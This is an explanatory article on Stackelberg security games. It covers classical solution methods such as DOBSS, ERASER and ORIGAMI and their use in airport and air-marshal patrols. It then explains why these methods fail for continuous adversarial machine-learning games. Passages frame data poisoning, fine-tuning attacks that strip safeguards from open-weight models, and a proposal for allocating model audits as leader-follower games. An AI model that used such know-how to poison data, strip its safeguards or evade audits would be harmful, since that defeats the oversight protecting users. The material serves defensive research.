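# Stackelberg security games with continuous, high-dimensional decisions: why classical equilibrium methods struggle when the players are learning algorithms

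## What a Stackelberg security game is, and how machine learning changes it

In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this in 1934 for competing firms, where one firm fixes its output and a rival who knows the figure then fixes its own. Security agencies later applied the model to guards and attackers. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2014) describes two systems built on it, ARMOR, which plans police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, and IRIS, which assigns air marshals to flights. Machine learning researchers now use Stackelberg games to study contests in which one side sets a model's parameters and the other then responds by tampering with its data or weights. The methods for finding the best first move mostly do not carry over to these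 contests.

### Commitment and best response

Suppose a defender has one guard to protect two targets, such as airport terminals. Each day she posts the guard at random, at the first terminal with probability p and at the second with probability 1 − p. An attacker watches for some weeks, works out p, and picks the terminal that gives him the highest expected utility, which is his *best response* to p. The defender is the *leader* and the attacker is the *follower*. Her probability distribution over postings is a *mixed strategy*. Posting the guard at the same terminal every day would be a *pure strategy*. The attacker's best response can switch from one terminal to the other as p changes, and the defender has to take this into account when she chooses p.

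Commitment requires that the leader cannot go back on her choice and that the follower sees it before he moves (Conitzer, 2016, *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*). Announcing a plan is not enough if she would gain by breaking it, because the attacker will expect her to break it. In the airport example, the attacker knows p but not where the guard will stand tomorrow. If he could learn the guard's position each day before acting, randomising would be no better for the defender than openly picking the better terminal to guard.

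In general the defender chooses α, the attacker chooses β, and their utilities are u_D(α, β) and u_A(α, β). If the attacker has a single best response to each α, written β*(α), the defender's problem is:

maximise u_D(α, β*(α)) over α, where β*(α) maximises u_A(α, β) over β.

Mathematicians call this a *bilevel problem* because the attacker's optimisation (the inner problem) sits inside the defender's (the outer problem). To compare two values of α, the defender has to know how the attacker would respond to each, so she needs to know u_A. The attacker needs only to see α and know his own utility.

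### Stackelberg and Nash equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It suits games in which the players move without seeing each other's choice. Conitzer, and separately Korzhyk and colleagues, use the same small game to show how much a Nash equilibrium can differ from a Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's utility first and the follower's second.

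| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, Up gives the leader more than Down whatever the follower does, so she plays Up, he plays Left, and she gets 1. If she can commit to Down first, he prefers Right and she gets 2. She can do better still by committing to a mix of Up and Down. He plays Right as long as the probability of Down is above one half, and she then gets 3 instead of 2 whenever the mix selects Up. Her expected utility approaches 2.5 as the probability of Down falls towards one half.

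At exactly one half the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 2.5 only if he chooses Right. The usual solution concept, *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, assumes that the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favour, so he chooses Right. Without a rule like this, the game has no best commitment, because the leader can always find a slightly better one. The assumption is milder than it sounds, since the leader can generally shift her strategy a little to make the follower strictly prefer the response she wants. A more cautious leader can instead assume that ties go against her, which gives the pessimistic version of the problem.

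In a finite zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the leader gets the same value whether or not the follower sees her mixed strategy first, provided both can randomise. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the most she can guarantee herself equals the least the follower can hold her to. This can fail if the players cannot randomise. In matching pennies, where one player wins if the coins match and the other if they differ, a player who must show her coin first loses every round, but she would have even odds if she chose at random and kept her coin hidden.

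Outside zero-sum games, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy is not hurt by moving first. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that her equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as her Nash payoffs. When ties are broken in her favour, this is because she can always commit to her part of a Nash equilibrium. The follower then picks whichever of his best responses gives her the highest payoff, so she gets at least her Nash payoff, and another commitment may give her more. This guarantee fails if she can commit only to pure strategies, as in matching pennies.

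### From human players to algorithms

*Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2019) explains what machine learning changes by contrasting two kinds of player. Classical game theory dealt with humans, whose decisions are generally discrete and low-dimensional, such as the choice of a terminal or flight. In adversarial machine learning, the study of learning systems under deliberate manipulation, algorithms make the decisions, and a decision is usually a long vector of real numbers, such as the weights of a neural network.

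I would not draw the line quite there.

A security agency that commits to coverage probabilities already chooses a continuous vector, and Korzhyk and colleagues note that the number of possible guard assignments grows exponentially with the size of the game. The attacker in the airport game still chooses from a short list of targets, whereas in machine learning the attacker, like the defender, chooses a point in a continuous space.

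Analysis in such spaces often uses a few terms from calculus. The *gradient* of a function of many variables is the vector of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction the function rises fastest. The *Hessian* is the square matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the function curves. A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so every local minimum is also a global one. A function is *concave* if its negative is convex. A *strongly convex* function curves upwards by at least some fixed positive amount in every direction, so it has exactly one minimum.

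When players choose vectors and do not randomise, whether the order of moves matters depends on convexity. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) studies zero-sum games in which a first player picks x to minimise a loss f(x, y) and a second player picks y to maximise it. If f is convex in x and concave in y, and the sets of choices are closed, bounded and convex, both orders of play give the same value. The loss of a neural network is rarely convex in x and concave in y, so the order can matter.

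Their counterexample is f(x, y) = sin(x + y). Whatever x the first player commits to, the second can choose y so that the sine equals 1. If the order is reversed, the player who wants a small loss can always bring it down to −1. The game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because at any pair (x, y) at least one player can do better by changing only their own choice. It does have a Stackelberg solution, and Jin and colleagues show that one always exists in their setting if f is continuous and the sets of choices are closed and bounded. They also point out that the standard formulation of adversarial training is sequential in this way, since a developer picks a classifier and an adversary then picks noise to fool it.

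Naveiro and Ríos Insua call their solution a Nash equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of the sequential game, in which the attacker's strategy is the whole rule β*(α) for responding to α. The simultaneous game can have a different solution.

### Three games between learning systems

**Changing the inputs to a fixed model.** In an example from Naveiro and Ríos Insua, a wine brand scores wines with a linear model, and a rival alters the wines' quality indicators so that the model will predict a score of zero. The brand is the defender and moves first, choosing α, a vector of 11 weights. The rival is the attacker, who sees the weights and then chooses β, an altered version of the data with 11 numbers for each of 3,263 wines, or 35,893 coordinates in total. The paper states both players' aims as costs, which are utilities with the sign reversed. The defender's cost is the squared error of the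 model's predictions on the altered data, plus a penalty on the weights. The attacker's cost is the squared distance between the predictions and the target of zero, plus the squared size of the changes to the data.

The attacker's space, which Naveiro (2022) calls "huge" in *Scalable methods for solving games in Adversarial Machine Learning*, has many coordinates, but the game is easier to solve than their number suggests. For fixed weights, the attacker's cost is strongly convex in β, so he has exactly one best response. His cost is also a sum over wines, and altering one wine does not affect the cost of altering another, so his problem splits into 3,263 separate problems of 11 numbers each.

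**Poisoning the training data.** The attacker can lead when the attack targets the training data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) considers a developer, the defender, who gathers training data from sources she does not control, such as the public web. The attacker plants a small fraction of poisoned examples, β, and the developer trains on the mixture. This swaps the roles in the bilevel problem. The attacker now maximises u_A(α*(β), β), where α*(β) is the set of weights that the defender's training produces from data containing β. The attacker's utility is the trained model's loss on clean validation data, and the defender's is minus the loss on the poisoned training set. Because the two losses are computed on different data, the game is not zero-sum.

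Lu and colleagues generate tens of thousands of poisoned points at once. For example, ten thousand greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels contain 7.84 million numbers. The follower chooses all the weights of a neural network. Her training loss is generally not convex, so she may not have a unique best response or a reliable way to find one.

**Fine-tuning released weights.** Publishing a language model's weights is close to a pure commitment, because anyone can inspect them and the developer cannot recall the copies. Choosing the weights at random before release would not hide anything, since the attacker sees which weights were drawn. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) studies a contest in which the defender releases a model with safeguards and an adversary then fine-tunes it, or trains it further, to remove them. The defender wants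 the model to stay safe after the attack and to remain useful. Without the second aim, she could defeat any tampering by overwriting the weights with noise.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) formulates the same contest as a nested problem. The defender looks for weights that minimise the success rate of harmful requests after the attacker's fine-tuning, subject to a minimum level of usefulness. The attacker can change every weight, so both players choose vectors of the same length. The experiments include models with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

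In this game, the best response β*(α) has to mean the best the attacker can do from α with limited computing power. His training loss depends only on the weights he ends up with, and with unlimited computing power he could reach any weights from any starting point. He would then do equally well whatever the defender released, so her choice matters only because his computing power is limited. Tamirisa and colleagues build this limit into their threat model, with 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example. They assume that the attacker will not use a large fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, since with that much he could train his own model without safeguards.

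### The narrow meaning of "security game"

None of these three contests is a "security game" in the technical sense used in research on guards and patrols. Korzhyk and colleagues define a security game as one in which the attacker picks a target from a finite list and the defender assigns limited resources to cover targets. Each player has two payoffs per target, one for when it is covered and one for when it isn't. Covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

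Such a game still fits the bilevel form. *Disciplined Bilevel Programming* (2026) gives an example in which the defender spreads coverage over n targets and the attacker chooses a probability for each. On one randomly generated instance, the computed allocation cut the defender's expected loss by about 80% compared with uniform coverage. The attacker's probabilities are continuous, but his expected payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs at the single targets, so he can never do better than attacking the best one. The defender can therefore work out his response from a list of n payoffs, one per target. Linear programming, the optimisation of linear functions under linear constraints, can use such a list, but none exists for the wine forger or the data poisoner.

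The narrow structure also helps when the defender doesn't know whether the attacker will observe her commitment, a problem that returns in machine learning. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of it, every Stackelberg strategy of the defender is also a Nash strategy. She can therefore play it without knowing whether anyone is watching. The guarantee fails once the attacker can strike several targets at once, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who alters thousands of inputs. In the poisoning experiments of Lu and colleagues, the order of the players changed the results significantly.

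## How games with a finite list of choices are solved exactly

When the attacker picks from a short list of options, the defender can find her best commitment by solving one linear program for each option. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this method in 2006, in *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to*. It works because the attacker never gains by randomising, so the defender can consider his options one at a time.

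### One linear program for each attacker option

The defender's mixed strategy α is now a list of probabilities, where α_i is the probability of her pure strategy i. She fixes one attacker option j and looks for the best mixed strategy among those that make j a best response:

maximise Σ_i α_i u_D(i, j) over α,

subject to Σ_i α_i u_A(i, j) ≥ Σ_i α_i u_A(i, k) for every attacker option k,

with α_i ≥ 0 for every i, and Σ_i α_i = 1.

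The first line is the defender's expected utility if the attacker chooses j. The second line restricts α to mixed strategies against which j is a best response. Because j is fixed, both lines are linear in α. The defender solves the program once for each j and keeps the solution with the highest value.

This search covers every mixed strategy α the defender might pick, because the attacker has at least one best response to α and the program for that response allows α. If an option is never a best response, its program has no solution and she skips it. Because the constraints use "≥", a mixed strategy that leaves the attacker indifferent between best responses j and k satisfies the constraints of both programs. By keeping the better result, the defender assumes that he breaks the tie in her favour, so the method finds a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

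The earlier game with rows Up and Down needs two programs. The one for Left has a value of 1 and the one for Right has a value of 2.5, so the leader uses the solution to the second and mixes Up and Down equally.

Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019) note in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games* that the running time is polynomial in the number of pure strategies of the two players. The difficulty comes from the length of these strategy lists rather than from solving the linear programs. Kalai (2026) discusses a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs, released by OpenAI on 24 November 2026, in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. With this algorithm, the number of arithmetic steps no longer has to grow with the number of digits in the payoffs.

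### Two targets and one guard

Suppose a guard stands at target 1 with probability c and at target 2 with probability 1 − c. If the attacker hits target 1 while the guard is away, he gains 4 and the defender loses 5. If he hits target 2 while the guard is away, he gains 2 and the defender loses 1. If he meets the guard, neither player gains or loses anything.

The attacker's expected payoff is 4(1 − c) from target 1 and 2c from target 2. Target 1 is a best response when 4(1 − c) ≥ 2c, or c ≤ 2/3. The program for target 1 maximises −5(1 − c) over values of c from 0 to 2/3. More coverage reduces the loss, so the solution is c = 2/3, with a value of −5/3. The program for target 2 maximises −c over values of c from 2/3 to 1. The defender wants as little coverage of target 1 as the constraint allows, so the solution is again c = 2/3, with a value of −2/3.

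Both programs pick the same coverage but give different values for it. The defender keeps the better one, so the equilibrium value is −2/3.

| c | Attacker's gain at target 1 | Attacker's gain at target 2 | He attacks | Defender's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | target 1 | −5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | target 1 | −2.5 |
| 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | either | −5/3 or −2/3 |
| 0.68 | 1.28 | 1.36 | target 2 | −0.68 |
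| 1 | 0 | 2 | target 2 | −1 |

At c = 2/3 the attacker gains 4/3 from either target, but the defender gets −2/3 if he chooses target 2 and −5/3 if he chooses target 1. She can protect herself by raising c to 0.68, which makes him strictly prefer target 2 and lowers her payoff only slightly. Setting c just below 2/3 is much worse for her, because he then attacks target 1, which she values most. Randomising still helps her. Openly posting the guard at target 1 every day would give her −1, and splitting the guard's time equally between the targets would give her −2.5.

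### Several types of attacker

The method slows down when the defender doesn't know which type of attacker she faces. Jain, Tsai and colleagues (2010) report in *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* that the Los Angeles airport police named this uncertainty as a major problem, since an attacker might be a well-funded terrorist or an amateur. The usual model is a *Bayesian Stackelberg game*, in which each type of attacker has its own payoffs and the defender knows only how likely each type is. She might put 20% on the well-funded attacker and 80% on the amateur. She then commits to one mixed strategy, and each type responds in his own way. The model takes the payoffs and probabilities as given.

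A linear program now has to fix a response for every type at once. With eight targets and two types there are 64 combinations of responses, and with five types there are 32,768. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the problem is *NP-hard* in general, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The Harsanyi transformation, an older approach, merges all the types into a single attacker whose strategies are these combinations, so the merged game can be exponentially larger than the original.

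The practical answer was DOBSS, an algorithm that Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Playing Games for Security*. DOBSS formulates the whole problem as one *mixed-integer linear program*, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each type and each target, one variable equals 1 if that type attacks that target and 0 otherwise, so five types and eight targets need 40 such variables. This works because each type's best response depends only on the defender's mixed strategy, and because her expected utility is a sum over types weighted by their probabilities.

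The problem is still NP-hard, so in the worst case the solver may have to search exponentially many combinations. Usually, though, it can rule out large groups of them without trying each one. DOBSS was fast enough to become the core of ARMOR, the airport's patrol planner.

### Coverage probabilities instead of schedules

The defender's list of choices can also be too long, because DOBSS needs a separate variable for every way of assigning guards to targets. The Los Angeles airport problem had roughly 800 assignments of dog teams to terminals, which is manageable. But Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, point out that 10 guards and 100 targets allow 1.7 × 10^13 assignments.

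Their way out uses a special feature of security games. If the attacker hits terminal 1, the damage depends on whether terminal 1 had a guard, and it makes no difference whether the other guards were at terminal 2 or terminal 3. The defender can therefore forget about whole assignments and choose only the probability c_t that each target t has a guard. Her expected utility from an attack on t is:

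u_D(t, c) = c_t × (her payoff if t is covered) + (1 − c_t) × (her payoff if t is uncovered).

The attacker's expected utility has the same form. For n targets and m guards, the defender now chooses n numbers instead of one probability for each of the "n choose m" assignments, and the game is described by 4n payoffs instead of a table with n entries for each assignment.

The defender still has to turn the coverage probabilities into daily guard assignments. Suppose two guards protect four targets and she wants coverage of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. She can send the guards to targets 1 and 2 on 40% of days, to targets 1 and 3 on another 40%, and to targets 2 and 4 on the remaining 20%. Target 1 then has a guard on 80% of days, and the other three targets also get the coverage she wanted.

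Kiekintveld and colleagues show that this always works if any guard can go to any target. The lists of n numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to m form a solid with flat sides. At each corner, at least n − 1 of the numbers must be 0 or 1, and the last one must be too because the total is a whole number. So each corner is an assignment, with m targets covered and the rest uncovered. Every other point of the solid is a weighted average of corners, and the weights are the probabilities of a mixed strategy.

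Their algorithm ERASER finds the best coverage with a single mixed-integer program:

maximise v over the coverage c, the attacked target a and the numbers v and w,

subject to v ≤ u_D(t, c) + (1 − a_t)Z for every target t,

0 ≤ w − u_A(t, c) ≤ (1 − a_t)Z for every target t,

with each a_t equal to 0 or 1, Σ_t a_t = 1, each c_t between 0 and 1, and Σ_t c_t ≤ m.

Exactly one a_t equals 1, and it marks the attacked target. Z is a number much larger than any payoff, so the upper limits have no effect for the other targets. For the attacked target, the term with Z is zero, so w must equal the attacker's utility there. Since w must also be at least his utility at every other target, the attacked target is a best response. The variable v is then the defender's utility from that attack.

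In this basic version, the whole-number variables are convenient but not necessary. The defender could instead solve n ordinary linear programs, one for each target, with the coverage probabilities as the variables. This is Conitzer and Sandholm's method again, but each program has n unknowns instead of an astronomical number, so the running time stays polynomial in the number of targets.

Air marshals are harder to schedule than airport guards because a marshal who flies out on one flight has to come back on another. Kiekintveld and colleagues extended ERASER to create ERASER-C, which assigns marshals to schedules that each cover several flights. Grouping flights this way makes some coverage probabilities impossible. If one marshal can take either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, the marshal can't cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 uncovered.

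ERASER-C is exact when every schedule has two flights and the schedules form no loop of odd length. For arbitrary schedules, the proof of exactness no longer applies, and ERASER-C can return coverage that no mixed strategy produces. In tests on realistic data, simple heuristics still came close to the computed coverage.

### Equalising the most attractive targets

A faster algorithm, ORIGAMI, also relies on the rule that coverage always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. It starts with the target that would give the attacker most if it were uncovered and adds coverage there until his expected gain falls to that of the next most attractive target. It then covers both together, keeping his gains equal, until a third target becomes equally attractive, and so on. To push his gain at target t down to a level x, the defender needs coverage of:

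c_t = (his uncovered payoff − x) / (his uncovered payoff − his covered payoff).

In the example with one guard and two targets, ORIGAMI begins with target 1, which is worth 4 to the attacker. Lowering this to 2, the value of target 2, takes coverage of (4 − 2) / (4 − 0) = 1/2, which leaves half of the guard's time. Each unit of coverage lowers the attacker's gain by 4 at target 1 but by only 2 at target 2, so reducing both gains equally takes twice as much coverage at target 2. Target 1 therefore receives another 1/6 and target 2 receives 1/3, for totals of 2/3 and 1/3, as in the linear programs.

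ORIGAMI stops when all the guards' time has been assigned or when some target is certain to be guarded, since more guards cannot make that target less attractive. The resulting coverage is the best the defender can achieve. If she moved coverage from one of the equally attractive targets to another, the attacker would strictly prefer the one she had weakened. Covering a target outside this group would waste guard time, because the attacker already has no reason to attack it.

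These steps don't use the defender's own losses. If her loss at target 1 were 50 instead of 5, she would still cover it with probability 2/3. Her losses matter only at the end, when the tie-breaking rule sends the attacker to whichever of the equally attractive targets she minds least. The attacker's payoffs determine the whole allocation, so an error in them leads to an error in the patrol plan.

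### Run times

Kiekintveld and colleagues compared the algorithms on a machine with 2 gigabytes of memory. The random game below has five guards. The Air Marshals problems combine public flight data with invented payoffs. ERASER solved the random game and the airport problem, and ERASER-C solved the two Air Marshals problems.

| Problem | DOBSS | ERASER or ERASER-C |
|---|---|---|
| Random game, 20 targets | 4.68 minutes | 0.002 seconds |
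| Dog patrols at Los Angeles airport, 784 assignments | 0.94 seconds | 0.23 seconds |
| Air Marshals, about 6,000 assignments | 4.74 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Air Marshals, about 85,000 assignments | out of memory after 435.6 seconds | 1.57 seconds |

In the random games, DOBSS ran out of memory not much beyond 20 targets. ERASER solved games with 3,000 targets and 25 guards in 13.3 minutes, although the defender has more than 10^60 assignments in such a game. ORIGAMI solved the same games in seconds. In a single trial with a million targets and 10,000 guards, it took about an hour and a half.

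These numbers are old, and a modern computer would improve on all of them. But the gap between the methods comes from how each one represents the game, and faster hardware would not make a program with 10^60 variables solvable. A large number of targets is not a problem in itself, because a million targets still form a list, and the attacker's expected gain at each one depends on a single coverage probability.

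### Use at airports, on flights and at sea

The Los Angeles airport police have used ARMOR since August 2007. By January 2009, checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles. The Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting IRIS on international flights in October 2009. Both systems compute coverage probabilities with ERASER-C and then draw a specific schedule at random.

The payoffs come from security experts. For the airport, they estimated the damage an attacker could do through each inbound road and the chance that a checkpoint would catch him. For the Air Marshals, one week of flights in a test region would have required 10,284 payoffs, four for each of 2,571 flights. IRIS calculates them from attributes of the flights, so its users had to enter only 114 values in that test.

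In simulations by Jain and colleagues with the airport's game models, three dog teams on computed schedules protected the terminals better than six teams that chose terminals uniformly at random, with an average defender utility of 1.11 compared with −1.47. On the Air Marshals data, uniform scheduling achieved 81% of the computed schedule's utility for the largest region. Both comparisons assume that the attacker has exactly the payoffs in the model and responds optimally, so the computed schedule had to do at least as well. They measure how much the computed schedule gains if the model is right.

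Evidence from the field is more limited. Checkpoints at the airport detected 30 drug offences in 2008, compared with 4 in a 15-month period before ARMOR. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since the number of checkpoints also changed. They ran no long-term controlled trial, partly because attackers watching the airport would see a mixture of old and new schedules and might behave differently than they would under either one alone. They did find a clear weakness in the old schedules, which never put a checkpoint in the same place on two consecutive days. A simulated attacker who looked for such patterns could exploit them.

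The US Coast Guard also uses a security game to plan patrols, as Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. Its system uses a "quantal response" model, in which the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. Citing two cost-benefit studies, Kim and colleagues write that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million.

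### When both lists are exponentially long

Coverage probabilities help when the defender has a huge number of assignments and the attacker has a modest number of targets. In other games, the attacker also has a huge number of options. He might choose a route through a road network, where the number of routes can grow exponentially with the number of roads. Solving one linear program per route is then infeasible. Double-oracle methods start with a few strategies and add best responses as they go, so they can sometimes avoid listing every strategy.

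Zero-sum games can often be solved efficiently even when the players have long lists of choices. Known algorithms find an equilibrium in polynomial time if each player can quickly compute a best response to any mixed strategy of the other and the game has some further structure. Blum and colleagues found that the same is true of only some games in which the players' interests are not exactly opposed.

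Their negative example takes place on a graph, a set of points joined by edges. Each player chooses a *matching*, a set of edges in which no two share a point. The follower wants his matching to share as many edges as possible with the leader's. The leader wants hers to overlap with a scrambled version of his, in which a fixed rule replaces each edge with another. Either player can compute a best response quickly, because there are fast algorithms for finding the most valuable matching in a graph. But unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the value of the leader's best commitment in every case.

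The follower copies the leader as far as he can, so if she commits to a single matching, he plays the same one. She then scores well only if her matching resembles its own scrambled version, and such a matching is hard to find. Computing his response to a given commitment is easy, but she has to search through the commitments for one whose response gives her a high score.

Blum and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for a class they call incentive games, provided that the leader can optimise a linear function over the follower's options. For example, a tax authority spreads a fixed amount of tax over different investments, and a taxpayer then picks the package of investments with the highest return after tax. There can be exponentially many packages. If the authority can also promise tax relief on particular packages, it can collect more revenue in equilibrium, because the relief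 steers the taxpayer towards packages that bring in more.

### Short lists in AI security

Some security problems involving AI have few enough targets for the finite method. Kim and colleagues propose using it to decide where auditors should look. They report no experiments, but they explain what the targets, guards and payoffs would be.

The clearest case is evaluating a model before release. The targets are areas of use such as coding, medicine and law, and the guards are a limited number of reviewers, either human experts or weaker language models. The payoffs reflect how often the model fails in an area and how much harm a failure does. Coding errors might be frequent but mostly minor, and medical errors rarer but more dangerous. The attacker is someone who looks for the area with the weakest checks, or a stand-in for the worst case. With two areas and one reviewer, the calculation would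 be the same as for two targets and one guard.

Kim and colleagues also suggest auditing the human feedback that developers use to train language models. They cite work in which poisoning 1% to 5% of such data shifted a model's outputs. A developer who cannot check every item could commit to a random audit that concentrates on the most influential data. Attackers would not know the exact policy, but they might learn which annotators the developer tends to recheck. The researchers regard full observation as a cautious assumption because a policy that works against a partly informed attacker should also work against one who knows less.

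Their third proposal concerns deployment, where a company decides which of its models should handle which tasks. They see more problems with the finite model here, because the tasks are open-ended and the payoffs can change quickly. Even in evaluation, nobody has a good way to quantify rare but severe failures, and a task that combines several tools may not fit any single target.

The evaluation game has a short list of targets because the auditor groups many uses into a few areas. She can solve the game to find how much reviewing to assign to medicine. Within medicine, someone trying to get harmful advice out of the model can still choose from an unlimited number of prompts, and Kim and colleagues leave those prompts to the reviewers.

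## Why the finite method breaks on continuous choices

The finite method solves a linear program for each of the attacker's options. With continuous choices, the attacker has infinitely many options, so the method can't check them all, and the program for a single option is usually not linear. The attacker's response can also change abruptly at points the defender doesn't know about.

### Putting a grid over the choices

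Rounding the choices to a grid makes the game finite but can leave too many options to search. In the wine game of Naveiro and Ríos Insua, a grid with ten values per variable gives the defender, who sets 11 weights, 10^11 possible models. The attacker, who sets 35,893 coordinates, has 10^35893 possible altered datasets, and no computer could go through even a tiny fraction of them.

The attacker can search each wine's 11 numbers separately, which helps a little. That leaves 3,263 × 10^11 combinations, or about 3 × 10^14. But the defender would have to repeat the search for each of her 10^11 models.

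Grids are usable in two or three dimensions. With 100 values per coordinate, a grid has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a million in three. At a millisecond per point, the million points take about 17 minutes, but the same spacing in 11 dimensions needs 10^22 points.

Smoothness lets the defender use a coarser grid. Suppose the utility changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the grid has spacing h in d dimensions. No point is further than h√d/2 from the nearest grid point, so the best grid point falls short of the true maximum by at most Lh√d/2. If the utility's curvature is at most M in every direction and its maximum is not on the boundary, the shortfall is at most Mh²d/8. Halving the spacing cuts this second bound to a quarter but multiplies the number of grid points by about 2^d, which is 2,048 for the 11 weights.

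More importantly, smoothness provides a gradient. The gradient gives the slope of the attacker's utility in all 35,893 directions, whereas evaluating the utility at a grid point gives one number. Software can compute the gradient in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute the utility.

### Weights do not behave like probabilities

If the defender averages two mixed strategies, her expected utility against a fixed response is the average of the two utilities, but averaging the weights of two models does not average their losses.

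A tiny version of the wine game shows what follows. There is one wine with one quality indicator, whose true value is 1. The attacker changes the indicator to β, and the model predicts a score of αβ. He wants a prediction of zero but pays for changing the data, so his cost is (αβ)² + (β − 1)². Setting the derivative to zero gives his best response:

β*(α) = 1/(1 + α²).

The prediction is then α/(1 + α²). It rises to 1/2 at α = 1 and then falls, because a larger weight gives the attacker more reason to tamper. If the wine's true score is 0.4, the defender predicts it exactly with α = 0.5 and also with α = 2. Halfway between them, at α = 1.25, the prediction is about 0.49. Her squared error therefore has two minima, even though each player's loss is a convex quadratic when the other's choice is fixed.

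Solving one program per response also fails in this example. In the airport game with two targets, target 1 was a best response for every coverage c from 0 to 2/3, so a single program searched that whole range. Here, each response is best against only two weights, α and −α, so each program would only compare those two, and the defender would need infinitely many programs. Choosing a probability distribution over models would make her expected utility linear again, but she would have infinitely many probabilities to set.

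### A response that jumps

The defender's utility after the attacker responds, u_D(α, β*(α)), can have a cliff in it even when u_D and u_A are both smooth. Suppose the attacker chooses β between −1 and 1, and the utilities are:

u_A = αβ and u_D = −β − α².

The attacker wants β to have the same sign as α, so his response jumps from −1 to 1 as α crosses zero.

| α | Attacker's response | Defender's utility |
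|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.75 |
| −0.1 | −1 | 0.99 |
| 0 | any β from −1 to 1 | between −1 and 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −1.25 |

If the defender starts at α = 0.5 and follows the gradient, she moves left, because her utility to the right of zero is −1 − α², which has a slope of −2α. With a step size of 0.1, she goes to 0.4, then 0.32, then 0.256. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to zero, so she never crosses it, and her utility approaches −1. Her utility would be near 1 just to the left of zero, but the slope on the right doesn't reflect this.

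Larger steps don't solve the problem. A step size of 0.6 takes her from 0.5 to −0.1, where her utility is 0.99, but the next step takes her back to 0.02, where it is about −1.

The defender's utility can also jump in finite games, as it did at c = 2/3 in the game with two targets. The finite method handles this by solving a program on each side of the jump and comparing the results. Two programs would also work here, because the attacker always has a best response at −1 or 1. But if the attacker chooses n numbers between −1 and 1 and his utility is the sum of the products α_iβ_i, he has 2^n extreme responses. With 20 coordinates, the defender's choices fall into about a million regions, and the defender's utility can jump wherever two regions meet.

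The cliff disappears if the attacker's utility includes a penalty for large changes. Suppose his utility is αβ − 0.05β². His best response is then 10α when α lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and it stays at −1 or 1 outside that range. The defender's utility falls steeply but continuously from 0.99 at α = −0.1 to −1.01 at α = 0.1. Gradient ascent with small steps from α = 0.5 now reaches the best commitment, α = −0.1. The attacker in the wine game has a penalty of this kind. A defender could also add one to her model of an attacker who has none, but she would then be solving a different game. Her solution works against the original attacker in this example, but it may not in others.

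### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

In the original example, the attacker is indifferent at α = 0. In the *optimistic* version of the problem, which corresponds to a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, he then plays −1, and the defender gets 1, the highest value possible in this game.

In the *pessimistic* version he plays 1, so committing to α = 0 gives her −1. She does much better with α = −0.1, and better still with −0.01 and −0.001. Her utility can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so the pessimistic problem has no maximiser. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) uses nearly the same example to show how the two versions differ.

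Salas proves that an optimistic solution exists if both utilities are continuous, both players' sets of choices are closed and bounded, and the attacker's set does not depend on α. Under these fairly mild conditions, the pairs (α, β) in which β is a best response to α form a closed and bounded set, and a continuous function always has a maximum on such a set.

The pessimistic version needs a further condition, usually that every best response to α is a limit of best responses to nearby values of α. The example fails this condition because β = 0.5 is a best response at α = 0 but not at any other α. Reformulating the problem may not help, since *A true single-level reformulation for pessimistic bilevel optimization* (2026) shows that its own reformulation can also lack a solution without extra assumptions. If the attacker has exactly one best response to every α, as in the wine game, the two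 versions are identical.

A more cautious model of the attacker can also restore a solution. Salas lets the follower choose any response whose utility is within a small tolerance ε of the best. In the example, an attacker facing a negative α might then choose a β as high as −1 + ε/|α|, up to the limit of 1. When |α| is at least ε/2, the defender can count on:

1 − ε/|α| − α².

This is largest when |α| is the cube root of ε/2. With ε = 0.002, she commits to α = −0.1 and gets at least 0.97. Moving away from zero lowers her payoff slightly through the α² term, but it makes the attacker lose more by choosing the response she fears.

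### Replacing the attacker's problem with equations

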